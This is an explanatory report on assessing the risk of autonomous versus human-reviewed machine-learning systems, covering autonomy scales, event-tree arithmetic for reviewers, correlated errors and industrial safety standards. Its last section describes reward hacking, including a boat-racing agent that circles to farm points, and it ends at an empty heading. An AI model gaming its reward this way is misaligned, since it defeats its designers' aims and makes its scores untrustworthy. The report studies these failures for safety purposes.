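# Risk assessment of autonomous machine-learning systems and of decision-support systems

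## Two ways a model's output takes effect

A machine-learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote out in full. Its output may be a number, a label, a sentence or a setting for a machine. Some systems act on their output directly. For example, a chess program makes the move, and a program that cools a building changes the fan speed. Others give their output to a person, such as a radiologist who sees a score next to a scan and decides whether to call the patient back.

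Risk assessment means working out what harm a system could cause, how likely and severe that harm is, and whether the risk is acceptable. For machine learning, much depends on what happens to the model's output. An autonomous system's output takes effect without a person approving it. A decision-support system gives its output to a person, who decides what to do. A supervised system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene.

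### One wrong output on two paths

A model might control the steam valve on a heated tank by reading the sensors every few seconds, estimating the liquid's temperature and setting the valve. If a sensor drifts, the model could estimate 60 degrees when the liquid is at 95, and open the valve without anything checking the estimate first. The pressure could then rise until a seal fails and steam scalds a technician nearby.

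A diagnostic tool might read a photograph of a mole and show a clinician a 3 per cent probability of melanoma, with advice that no biopsy is needed. When the mole is in fact a melanoma, the error harms the patient only if the clinician follows the advice and the tumour grows before anyone looks again. The clinician may find the mole suspicious and take a biopsy anyway, but people tend to accept automated advice even when they have evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias.

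The usual vocabulary for describing both paths comes from risk management for medical devices. The international standard ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), defines harm, hazard, hazardous situation, risk and residual risk. The table's wording for severity comes from Scilife, a supplier of quality-management software.

| Term | Meaning | The valve | The score |
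|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | Steam under pressure | A falsely reassuring score |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a hazard | A technician stands beside the overheating tank | The patient goes home without a biopsy |
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment | Burns | A cancer that has spread |
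| Severity | A measure of the possible consequences of a hazard | Anything from a blister to a death | Anything from a larger operation to a death |
| Risk | The probability that harm occurs, combined with its severity | How often the valve leads to burns, and how bad they are | How often a missed melanoma does damage, and how much |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once control measures are in place | What remains after fitting a pressure-relief valve | What remains after a second clinician checks the low scores |

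What counts as the hazard in the first row can be ambiguous. Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, works through a case in which a software bug causes a screen to show the wrong medicine, and the patient takes it and goes into allergic shock. A manufacturer can defend calling either the display or the medicine the hazard. If the hazard is the last link before the patient's exposure, it is the medicine. If it is the device's own outward misbehaviour, it is the display, but then the patient is never directly exposed to the hazard. According to the institute, this ambiguity arises only with information. Live wires and toxic materials are both the device's misbehaviour and the last link before exposure. The vocabulary therefore fits the valve easily and the score slightly less well. International regulators have had to deal with the same difficulty. NAMSA, another consultancy, summarised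 the draft of IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) as covering direct and indirect harms, and hazards from information that is late, inappropriate or wrong.

General standards on AI define "risk" as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This definition suits a company managing its business, as ISO (2026) pointed out in the final draft of its guidance on machine learning in medical devices. A product launch that slips by a month is a risk in that sense, but it is a risk in the medical sense only if the delay hurts somebody.

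Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, offer a better way to compare the valve and the score than simply calling the valve more dangerous. They write about clinical AI that moves from digital advice to physical action, where an error can cause immediate and lasting bodily harm, and they would limit what a system may do by how recoverable its failures are. In their account, recoverability depends on whether someone can detect the failure, whether someone can interrupt it, whether its effects can be reversed or treated, and whether the consequences have a limit. The valve's failures are harder to interrupt because there may be only seconds to act, compared with days or weeks for the score. But they are easier to detect, because a burst seal is obvious, while a patient with a missed melanoma looks healthy until the disease shows.

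### Deciding, supervising, or neither

Three common phrases describe a person's role by their position relative to a decision loop. An Australian government glossary, *Key terms*, describes a human "in the loop" as someone who reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision, which is decision support. With a human "on the loop", the system operates by itself under a person's supervision. "Over the loop" is a less precise phrase for people who set the limits and check the results afterwards without judging individual cases. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, describes such an arrangement for an administration that uses AI to prioritise inspections. Officials there define the purpose, validate the operating rules, audit the results, and can suspend the system if it has unwanted effects, but they do not approve each ranking.

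Whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends on what happens if they do nothing. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's older ten-level scale of automation, which the review *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* reproduces, includes both cases. At level 5, the machine carries out its preferred action only if the user approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the user vetoes the action within a fixed time. If a clinician is called away to another patient before responding, the machine does not act at level 5 but does at level 6.

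A supervised system therefore starts to act without anyone having approved the case, as a fully autonomous one does, but a supervisor has a chance to stop the action. The value of that chance varies. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) describe a real estate company that lost over 420 million dollars. Its model misjudged prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, and its automated system went on to buy more than 6,000 houses. A competitor that used human supervision was relatively unharmed. The two companies may have differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for a general rule, and Tan and colleagues do not propose one. They warn that supervision can make a system harder to control because it adds complexity and can make it unclear who is responsible as a situation unfolds.

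Writers also use the phrases inconsistently. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) proposes a software agent that prepares low-risk packages of work for clinicians to review, and describes the supervision as "human-on-the-loop". If the clinician reviews each package before anything happens, that person is in the loop by the glossary's definition. Asking who approved a particular case, and when, is safer than relying on the phrases.

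### The A0 to A4 scale

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, sets out a five-level scale for clinical software. The levels depend mainly on who has authority to execute an action and whether a person has authorised the specific case. The paper also describes each arrangement by how strongly the output influences the decision, how far ahead in time the system acts, and whether its scope can change. The table applies the scale to one task per level.

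| Level | Name | What the system does | A task at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Supplies information | Showing a patient's potassium results for the past year |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a course of action | Advising a clinician that a mole needs no biopsy |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that runs once a clinician authorises it | Filling in admission orders for a doctor to sign |
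| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits, with no approval of the case | Adjusting an insulin pump every few minutes |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts as it goes | Running a patient's blood-pressure treatment for months, changing drugs and ordering tests |

The two most important boundaries are the step from A1 to A2, which Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary, and the step from A2 to A3, the delegation boundary. Below the first, a clinician who agrees with the advice still has to write the order. At A2 the order already exists and the clinician only has to authorise it, which on a busy ward may mean one click. Liu and Liu require that authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. At A3 the system acts without anyone approving the case at the time. By the definitions given earlier, A2 is still decision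 support and A3 is autonomous.

Existing products fall on both sides of these lines. The handbook chapter *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes a tool from Epic, the maker of electronic health records, that can query clinical data and fill in order sets in advance. This use is A2 if a doctor must sign the orders. The same chapter describes inbox tools that draft replies to patients and, in some configurations, send them. Drafting for a clinician to send is A2 and sending is A3, so changing one setting can move a product across the delegation boundary. Liu and Liu therefore classify a task and its action within a particular workflow rather than a whole product. Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), which is A3 wherever no clinician approves each renewal.

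A system's level of autonomy can vary from patient to patient. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) propose a tool that acts alone on cases that meet set criteria and only advises on the rest. An assessor would have to estimate the risk for each group separately, and also the risk that the tool puts a patient in the wrong group.

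The scale is a proposal, and Liu and Liu say that independent evaluation still has to show whether different people would assign the same levels. ISO published its machine-learning guidance for medical devices in June 2026, excluding devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) reports that the guidance has a competing six-level scale, running from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning. Level numbers are not interchangeable between scales. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, level 2 means advice that a clinician must approve, while in the scale for surgical robots in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, it means autonomy over a whole task.

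### The contrast in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contains a clear early statement of the idea that advice is the safer route. The paper lists research problems connected with accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, and gives growing autonomy as one of three trends that make such work more pressing. It contrasts systems that only output a recommendation, which "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", with machines that control industrial processes, where people may be unable to correct or oversee the harm. The remark takes up two sentences of a long paper and is not supported by data. Its example of the harmless kind is speech systems, and the claim is much easier to defend for a system that mishears a word than for a tool that misses a cancer.

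In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) divided applications differently, into three groups. Cyber-physical systems, such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, join computation to physical parts. Decision sciences use algorithms to help people make important decisions, such as those about parole, medical treatment and loans. Data products, such as advertising placement and spam filters, automate information. Varshney and Alemzadeh wrote that people are "in the loop in a different way" in decision sciences than in cyber-physical systems, but they considered many bad outcomes in decision sciences truly harmful and felt in near-real time. They placed only data products outside the scope of safety, because the consequences of an error are neither immediate nor severe.

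This relies on a definition of risk that is close to ISO's but not identical. Varshney and Alemzadeh define risk as the expected value of an outcome's cost, and count an outcome as harm only when its cost passes some threshold. They treat epistemic uncertainty separately, as the case where nobody knows the probabilities well enough to compute an expectation. Their example comes from a model that predicted which IBM employees would resign. If the data contain one employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without promotion, and nobody similar, the model's prediction for that person is little more than a guess. They sent such cases to a person for inspection, which works when there is time. When decisions take place in milliseconds, they note, the only workable option is a mechanism that stops the operation in a reasonable way.

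Their grouping also conflates whether the output moves something physical with whether a person approves each case. Varshney and Alemzadeh's main example of a cyber-physical system with a human in the loop is a surgical robot, which moves instruments inside a patient's body on a surgeon's commands. Software that renews prescriptions moves nothing physical, but it is the autonomous system of the two because it may act without human approval.

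Both papers, and much of the later guidance, assume that a human decision-maker lowers risk. ISO's final draft comes close to stating this outright. It explains that machine-learning devices can generate treatment options, choose one and carry it out with little or no user action, and that therefore "human oversight is critical for their safe application". The reasoning is plausible, but a person can lower the risk only by changing some of the model's outputs, and will sometimes change a correct one. Evidence from real decisions is needed to show whether these changes lower risk overall.

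### How common each arrangement is in medical trials

Medicine has more of that evidence than most fields, though the two arrangements are very unequally represented. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of clinical studies, and found 8,532 trials involving AI through April 2026. Rokach sorts them into four levels of autonomy. At Level 1, the system runs silently and does not influence care. At Level 2, it provides advice to clinicians, who keep full authority. At Level 3, it is part of the workflow, for instance by reordering a queue or triggering an alert. At Level 4, it changes treatment without mandatory human review of each decision.

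Only 184 trials, about 2 per cent, reached Level 4. Rokach gives no totals for the lower levels, but a separate count by stage of development fills some of the gap:

| Stage of development | Trials | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of decision support | 3,368 | A clinician or patient |
| Retrospective validation | 3,259 | Nobody; the data are old |
| Silent prospective evaluation | 1,802 | Nobody; care teams do not see the output |

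In roughly 59 per cent of the trials, the model's output did not affect any patient's care. Such trials can measure a model's accuracy, but not how clinicians use it.

The figures are uncertain because language models assigned most of the labels and the two counts disagree. In the count by stage of development, only six trials are labelled semi-autonomous. Rokach attributes the mismatch to inconsistent labelling and prefers the figure of 184. That figure probably still misses some autonomous systems, because Level 3 includes automated order entry that does not require a clinician's override at each encounter, which could be A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. Rokach also uses the labels A1 and A2, but Rokach's A2 means that the output triggers a clinical action without mandatory review, which is nearly the reverse of Liu and Liu's A2. A registry counts research, so these figures are weak evidence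 of how many systems of each kind hospitals use.

In 125 of the Level 4 trials, the system controls blood glucose, mostly by adjusting insulin for people with diabetes. About ten trials concern anaesthesia or sedation, about ten concern breathing and oxygen, and smaller groups cover blood pressure and nerve stimulation. Rokach observes that these systems all have a stable physiological signal that they can measure continuously and use to guide treatment. A system that misses a melanoma gets no such signal to alert it to the error. Many of the glucose systems rely on model-predictive control, an established engineering method that computes each dose from a model of the body, so their results are only partial evidence about systems that learn.

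In one registered trial, a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error from feedback, doses the sedative ciprofol during surgical abortion and is compared with experienced anaesthesiologists. No anaesthesiologist takes part in the system's dosing decisions, but it handles only one drug during one procedure and must keep the patient within a predefined range of sedation. These features suggest A3. Rokach describes the system's policy as continuously adapting to patient feedback, and the more that adaptation changes what the system may do, the closer the system comes to A4.

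## Calculating risk with and without a human reviewer

An event tree is a simple way to work out whether a human reviewer makes a model's output safer. It starts from a single event and branches wherever something can go right or wrong. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching its end. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical equipment, includes event trees in its guidance on plant safety systems (IEC, 2016). Engineers use them for chemical plants, and the same arithmetic works for a diagnostic tool.

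### The two trees

The tree for an autonomous system has one fork. The model is wrong with probability p, and every wrong output takes effect, so the error rate is p.

With a human reviewer, each branch splits again. If the model is wrong, the reviewer corrects the output with probability d, the correction rate. If the model is right, the reviewer replaces the output with a wrong decision with probability w, the wrongful override rate.

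| Model's output | What the reviewer does | Final decision | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Puts it right | Right | pd |
| Wrong | Fails to put it right | Wrong | p(1 − d) |
| Right | Lets it stand | Right | (1 − p)(1 − w) |
| Right | Replaces it with a wrong decision | Wrong | (1 − p)w |

Adding the two rows that end in a wrong decision gives the error rate with a reviewer:

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)w

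The reviewer helps only if this is less than p. Cancelling p from both sides leaves (1 − p)w < pd, which means that the reviewer must remove more errors than they add. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > w / (w + d)

If the model's error rate is below the threshold, the model does better without a reviewer. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool for its clinicians should instead compare the error rate with a reviewer to the clinicians' error rate without the tool.

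### 10,000 cases

Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. Without a reviewer, it makes 500 errors. Now suppose an assessor expects a reviewer to correct 90 per cent of the wrong outputs and to override 2 per cent of the right ones. That reviewer would leave 50 errors in place and add 190 among the 9,500 right outputs, for a total of 240.

If the reviewer really corrects only 40 per cent of the wrong outputs, 300 errors stay in place and the total is 490. Somebody has then checked 10,000 cases to prevent ten errors. Now suppose the developer improves the model until only 1 per cent of its outputs are wrong:

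| Model error rate | Correction rate | Errors left in place | Errors added | Total with reviewer | Total without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 50 | 190 | 240 | 500 |
| 5% | 40% | 300 | 190 | 490 | 500 |
| 1% | 90% | 10 | 198 | 208 | 100 |
| 1% | 40% | 60 | 198 | 258 | 100 |

With the better model, the reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of wrong outputs raises the number of errors from 100 to 258. This reviewer reduces errors only when the model's error rate is above about 4.8 per cent, so the review was barely worthwhile at 5 per cent. Even a reviewer who corrected every wrong output, but overrode right ones just as often, would reduce errors only when the model's error rate was above about 2 per cent. To reduce errors at a 1 per cent error rate, the reviewer who corrects 40 per cent would have to override fewer than about one in 250 right outputs.

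d and w would probably change with the model. A reviewer who comes to trust it may override it less often, whether it is right or wrong. If w fell to 0.2 per cent and d to 25 per cent, the total would be about 95 errors, slightly fewer than with no review. d would probably fall even if the reviewer tried just as hard. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where errors are very costly, points out that greater accuracy makes the remaining errors rarer, and human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets.

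The same paper gives a reason to consider the number of errors as well as the error rate. If AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by 50%. Removing a reviewer often removes the limit on how many cases a system can handle, so an autonomous system with a lower error rate can still do more harm in total.

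### When some errors are worse than others

Let S be the severity of a model error that stands, and T the severity of an error that the reviewer introduces. The risk per case is pS without a reviewer, and p(1 − d)S + (1 − p)wT with one. The reviewer now lowers risk only if

p > wT / (wT + dS)

With d at 40 per cent and w at 2 per cent, the threshold falls from 4.8 to 0.5 per cent if an uncorrected model error is ten times as severe as a reviewer's error, and rises to 33 per cent if the reviewer's error is ten times as severe. In the first case, the reviewer who raised the number of errors from 100 to 258 would lower risk, because preventing 40 severe errors would outweigh adding 198 milder ones.

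This formula assigns severity according to who made the error. In diagnosis, severity depends more on the type of error, since a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm, whoever is responsible. An assessor can therefore draw one tree for patients who have the disease and another for those who do not, each with its own p, d and w. In an invented example, the model is wrong for 10 per cent of patients with cancer, d is 30 per cent and w is 5 per cent. Among patients without cancer, the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, d is 60 per cent and w is 1 per cent.

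| | Model alone | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers among 100 patients with cancer | 10 | 11.5 |
| False alarms among 9,900 patients without cancer | 495 | 292 |

With the reviewer, the system makes 40 per cent fewer errors in total but misses 1.5 more cancers on average. A single accuracy figure would not show this trade-off. Whether the reviewer lowers risk depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. If the number is more than about 135, the model is safer alone.

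Review also takes time. If the time for one review is c, in the same units as severity, review is worthwhile only when pdS > (1 − p)wT + c. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests a simple case, in which an AI reviewer checks drafts against lines of company accounts. The experimenter counted each lookup as 3 minutes and an escaped error as 10 hours. Nine lookups, or 27 minutes, caught every planted defect. If d is 100 per cent and there are no wrongful overrides, checking everything is worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5 per cent, of drafts contain an error.

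### Why d must come from the model's mistakes

A reviewer who is right 95 per cent of the time cannot be assumed to catch 95 per cent of the model's errors. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that an imperfect AI can still make a laboratory safer. If a researcher spots 80 per cent of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70 per cent, Radpour multiplies their miss rates, 20 and 30 per cent, and concludes that both will miss only 6 per cent of hazards.

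Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only if the person and the assistant miss hazards independently. With the same miss rates, the share of hazards that both miss could be anything from zero to 20 per cent, and at 20 per cent the assistant catches nothing that the person misses. Radpour acknowledges that the errors must be only weakly correlated, and expects them to be, because a language model does not get tired or distracted. But some problems, such as a mislabelled bottle, can make a hazard hard for both to spot.

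Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 cases are easy and 1,000 are hard. The model and the reviewer, working separately, each get 1 per cent of the easy cases and 41 per cent of the hard ones wrong, so each has an overall error rate of 5 per cent. If their errors were independent across all the cases, both would be wrong in 25 cases. Instead, both would be wrong in about 169, nearly all of them hard, and d would be 66 per cent instead of 95. This is true even though neither sees the other's answer and their errors are independent within each group.

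Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general formula for a person and a machine that examine a case separately:

P(both fail) = P(machine fails) × P(person fails) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the cases difficult for the machine are also difficult for the person. In the example above it is 0.0144, almost six times the product of the two error rates. A negative covariance would mean that each tended to do better on cases that were difficult for the other, and multiplying the error rates would then overstate the risk. Engineers already knew this problem from backup systems, and *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* traces the explanation to work from 1985 on why components of different design still fail together.

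*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides the data needed to check for such dependence. People and AI models answered the same 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a statement was true. Committees of three people, working without AI help, were wrong on 37.5 per cent of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 34.7 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 13 per cent, but the published figures imply that both were wrong on 22 per cent. The committees were right on 62.5 per cent of all questions but on only 36.7 per cent of those that Sonnet got wrong, and d corresponds to the 36.7 per cent.

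The results also test the threshold. On 12.7 per cent of the questions the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong, and on 15.5 per cent the reverse was true. Giving the committee the final say on every question would therefore have produced a slightly higher error rate than using Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for models and recruited their raters online, so these percentages do not apply to radiologists.

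Seeing the model's output may also influence a person's judgement, which is a separate source of dependence. When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, committee accuracy fell to 20.6 per cent on the questions Sonnet got wrong but rose on those it got right, so overall accuracy barely changed. The study did not isolate the effect of the assistance, but the drop suggests that measuring d with people who have not seen the output could be misleading.

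### A correction rate belongs to a mix of cases

Even a properly measured d may not apply in another setting. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic numbers for a tool that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays. When the tool misses a cancer, the reader still catches it in 82 per cent of easy cases but only 10 per cent of difficult ones. In a trial where a fifth of the cases are difficult, readers catch 39 per cent of the cancers the tool misses. In ordinary practice, where a tenth are difficult, the same readers using the same tool catch 54 per cent.

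The example also shows which improvements to a tool are worth making. In ordinary practice, readers using the tool miss 18.9 per cent of cancers. Cutting the tool's misses tenfold on easy cases lowers this only to 18.7 per cent, because readers catch most of those cancers anyway. The same cut on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1 per cent. Even with a perfect tool, readers would miss 16.6 per cent, because they sometimes dismiss a cancer that the tool has marked. Povyakalo and Strigini later worked on real readings. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) warn that common assessment methods can miss cases where a computer aid makes decisions worse.

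Measuring d takes a lot of data because only the model's errors count towards it. If reviewers corrected 40 errors in a sample of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for d is roughly 30 to 50 per cent. With w at 2 per cent, the threshold could lie between just under 4 and just over 6 per cent, so the assessor could not tell whether review helps a model with a 5 per cent error rate. Finding 100 errors takes about 2,000 cases at that error rate and about 10,000 at 1 per cent, and someone has to establish the right answer for each case.

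Planting errors is cheaper, but the result depends on which errors the experimenter plants. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 29 per cent of planted errors when the rating was off by two points and 55 per cent when it was off by four. Adding disease cases to a trial has a similar drawback. Strigini and colleagues note that fewer than 1 per cent of women in a screening programme have cancer, and that readers may behave differently in a trial where many more do.

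An assessor without good data on d can at least try a range of values. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-assistance programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors an AI flags, and repeats the calculation with 60 and 100 per cent. If the case for a human reviewer disappears when d drops from 90 to 40 per cent, as it nearly does in the worked example, the assessor needs to measure d before relying on the reviewer.

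### One model at many sites

An average error rate also leaves out how errors cluster. Suppose that 100 hospitals each use a different model, and that each model has a 1 per cent chance per year of developing a fault that makes it miss 50 cancers. Together, the hospitals can expect 50 missed cancers a year. If the faults are independent, then in about three years out of four at most one hospital has a fault, and the chance of five or more faulty hospitals in one year is about 0.3 per cent.

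If all 100 hospitals use the same model, a fault in it affects all of them. The expected number of missed cancers is still 50 a year, but it now comes from a 1 per cent chance of missing 5,000. With N sites, a fault probability q at each, and a correlation ρ between the faults at any two sites, the number of faulty sites has a variance of

Nq(1 − q)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

In this example, the standard deviation rises from about one hospital when ρ is 0 to about ten when ρ is 1. Tan and colleagues say more generally that the maximum harm is probably lower for a system that affects 42 people than for one used worldwide.

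Human reviewers reduce the size of such an event only as far as they can spot that particular fault. If they correct 40 per cent of the errors it causes, 3,000 missed cancers remain. A fault that looks normal to one radiologist may well look normal to the rest. But 100 hospitals have many more chances to notice something odd, and a single report could lead the supplier to withdraw the model everywhere, provided somebody collects reports across sites.

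Buying models from several suppliers should lower ρ, though perhaps by less than a hospital would hope. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar errors, even after accounting for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that using models from different families made errors less correlated but did not remove the models' shared blind spot. Both papers study language models, so they are only indirect evidence about tools that read scans.

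### Corrections that come too late

A correction prevents harm only if it arrives in time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time for the harm to develop

In the event tree, d should therefore be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer recognises and corrects before the harm occurs. In the earlier example of a steam valve that opens because a sensor has drifted, an operator might recognise 90 per cent of the wrong settings but close the valve in time in only 30 per cent of those cases. Then d is 27 per cent and, with w at 2 per cent, the threshold rises from 2.2 to 6.9 per cent.

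An assessor needs to estimate the probability that a fault will become dangerous before the operator responds, including in difficult conditions. Comparing average times is not enough, because both times vary. An operator who takes 40 seconds on average may take two minutes when another alarm is sounding, and a fault that usually takes a minute to become dangerous may sometimes take 20 seconds.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that the person needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. A supervisor who sees the error immediately but cannot stop the machine has a d of zero. Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which the event tree also calculates.

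When a doctor must approve each order, a wrong order does no harm while it awaits a signature, so the doctor has no deadline for noticing the error. But requiring approval also delays correct orders. If an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis sits unsigned for two hours, the patient may suffer even though the model was right and the doctor eventually agreed. The tree needs an extra branch for harm from delay, which neither d nor w includes.

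### How much credit chemical engineers give an operator

Chemical engineers have long had to decide how much risk reduction to credit to a person at a plant. In layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), they estimate how often something goes wrong, such as a fuel tank overfilling, and multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. A safeguard that fails one time in ten lowers the result by a factor of ten.

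HSE, the UK's Health and Safety Executive, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. It accepts one in a hundred as the best achievable figure, where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps checking them. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that claims the operator's response reduces risk by a factor of more than ten must treat the alarm and the response as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet the much stricter requirements of BS EN 61511, the British version of IEC 61511.

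*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which a UK industry and regulators' group wrote after the Buncefield fuel depot exploded in 2005, limits the credit for an operator's response to a tenfold reduction in risk if the alarm comes through the plant's ordinary control system. With full credit for the operator, a tank that would overfill once in ten years without safeguards is counted as overfilling once in 100 years. The group's table of tolerable frequencies for accidents that kill several people starts at one accident in 10,000 years, so a further factor of 100 has to come from other safeguards or from the chance that an overflow does not ignite or reach anyone.

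The group also sets conditions for giving any credit. There must be enough time to stop the flow safely. The alarm must not come from the gauge whose failure caused the problem, and the operator must not rely on a valve that has already failed to close. In the simplest form of LOPA, two safeguards that depend on the same operator count as one. These rules deal with the same dependence that the covariance measures. A clinician who checks a model's advice against the model's own summary of the patient's record has a similar problem, because the check depends on the same model that may have made the error.

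Practice varies more than the official limits suggest. AIChE's *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* reports that some practitioners give an operator no credit, while others claim a factor of more than ten. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2026) argues that companies should not dismiss operators, because an operator can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. But its *LOPA and Human Factors* says companies have to demonstrate that operators respond fast enough, and usually have to repeat the demonstration at least once a year.

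A failure rate of one in ten corresponds to a d of 90 per cent, the optimistic assumption in the worked example. But HSE's figure describes an operator who responds to an alarm. A clinician reading a model's output usually gets no signal that the output is wrong, so anyone who assumes 90 per cent for a clinician needs evidence for it. The usual LOPA sum also has no equivalent of w. Shutting down a plant unnecessarily mostly costs the company money, whereas wrongly overriding a model can injure the patient.

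### Controllability in cars

Car manufacturers have to judge how much they can rely on a driver. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in production road vehicles, engineers rate each possible malfunction for severity, exposure and controllability. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, explains controllability as the ability of a driver or passenger to override the automation and avoid injury.

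The standard has four controllability classes, from C0, for situations that people can generally control, to C3, for those that are difficult or impossible to control. The ratings for severity, exposure and controllability together determine how rigorous the design and testing must be. If two faults are equally severe and drivers are equally exposed to them, the one that a driver can easily correct gets less demanding requirements. In LOPA, by contrast, the operator's response reduces the estimated frequency of an accident.

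NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has applied the method to automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. A driver holding the wheel might easily correct a small unwanted steering movement. If the same car lets the driver look away, the fault is just as likely and dangerous, but the engineers can no longer justify the same controllability rating. They must either make the steering system more reliable or show that the driver can still take over in time.

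## Systems that act inside games and simulators

A Go program is fully autonomous, since nobody approves its moves. It may play huge numbers of bad games during training, but this is acceptable because a lost game injures no one. The risk without a reviewer, given earlier as pS, stays low even when the error rate p is high, because the severity S is close to zero.

### Four conditions for a closed environment

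Four features of the game's set-up keep S low regardless of the program's quality, and an assessor can check each of them.

| Condition | In a game of Go | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rules | The rules settle which moves are legal and what each one does | Whether the system can affect anything except through the permitted actions |
| Reset | The next game starts from an empty board | Whether someone can restore the starting state, and at what cost |
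| Full log | The game record contains every move in order | Whether the log captures every action, and whether the system can alter it |
| No outsiders | Only the players have a stake, and they can lose only a game | Whether the effects can reach any other person, property or system |

When all four conditions hold, researchers can provoke failures thousands of times and study each one. Much of what they have learned is about failures that would be expensive or dangerous to discover elsewhere.

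### The boat that did not finish the race

In reinforcement learning, designers express what they want as a reward, a number that the system learns to maximise. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim anyway.

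The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. A high reward is therefore no evidence that the designers chose the right reward. An assessor who saw only the scores would have rated the agent better than a person and missed the problem, which counting finished races would have revealed immediately.

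DeepMind (2020) explains the failure as a fault in reward shaping, which means paying an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. Such payments can change which behaviour scores best unless they are potential-based. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, a potential-based payment has the form

payment = Φ(state after) − Φ(state before)

where Φ depends only on the state. If Φ were the boat's distance along the course, the agent would gain points by going forward and lose them by coming back. The payments around a full circle would add up to zero.

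This repair works for shaping rewards, but designers often cannot write down the true goal and have to use a proxy. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* defines a proxy as unhackable if increasing it can never reduce the true reward. It proves that when the agent can choose any policy, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, which makes the proxy useless for training. Useful unhackable proxies exist when the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from. The theorem does not show that training will find a harmful policy, or how much harm that policy would do, but it suggests that restricting what a system can do is a sounder safeguard than trying to perfect its reward.

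Amodei and colleagues call exploiting a flawed reward "reward hacking", and distinguish it from negative side effects, where the reward leaves out something that matters. Their example of a side effect is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster. The boat had both problems, but its fires and collisions did no harm because nobody was aboard.

### Superhuman play with a blind spot

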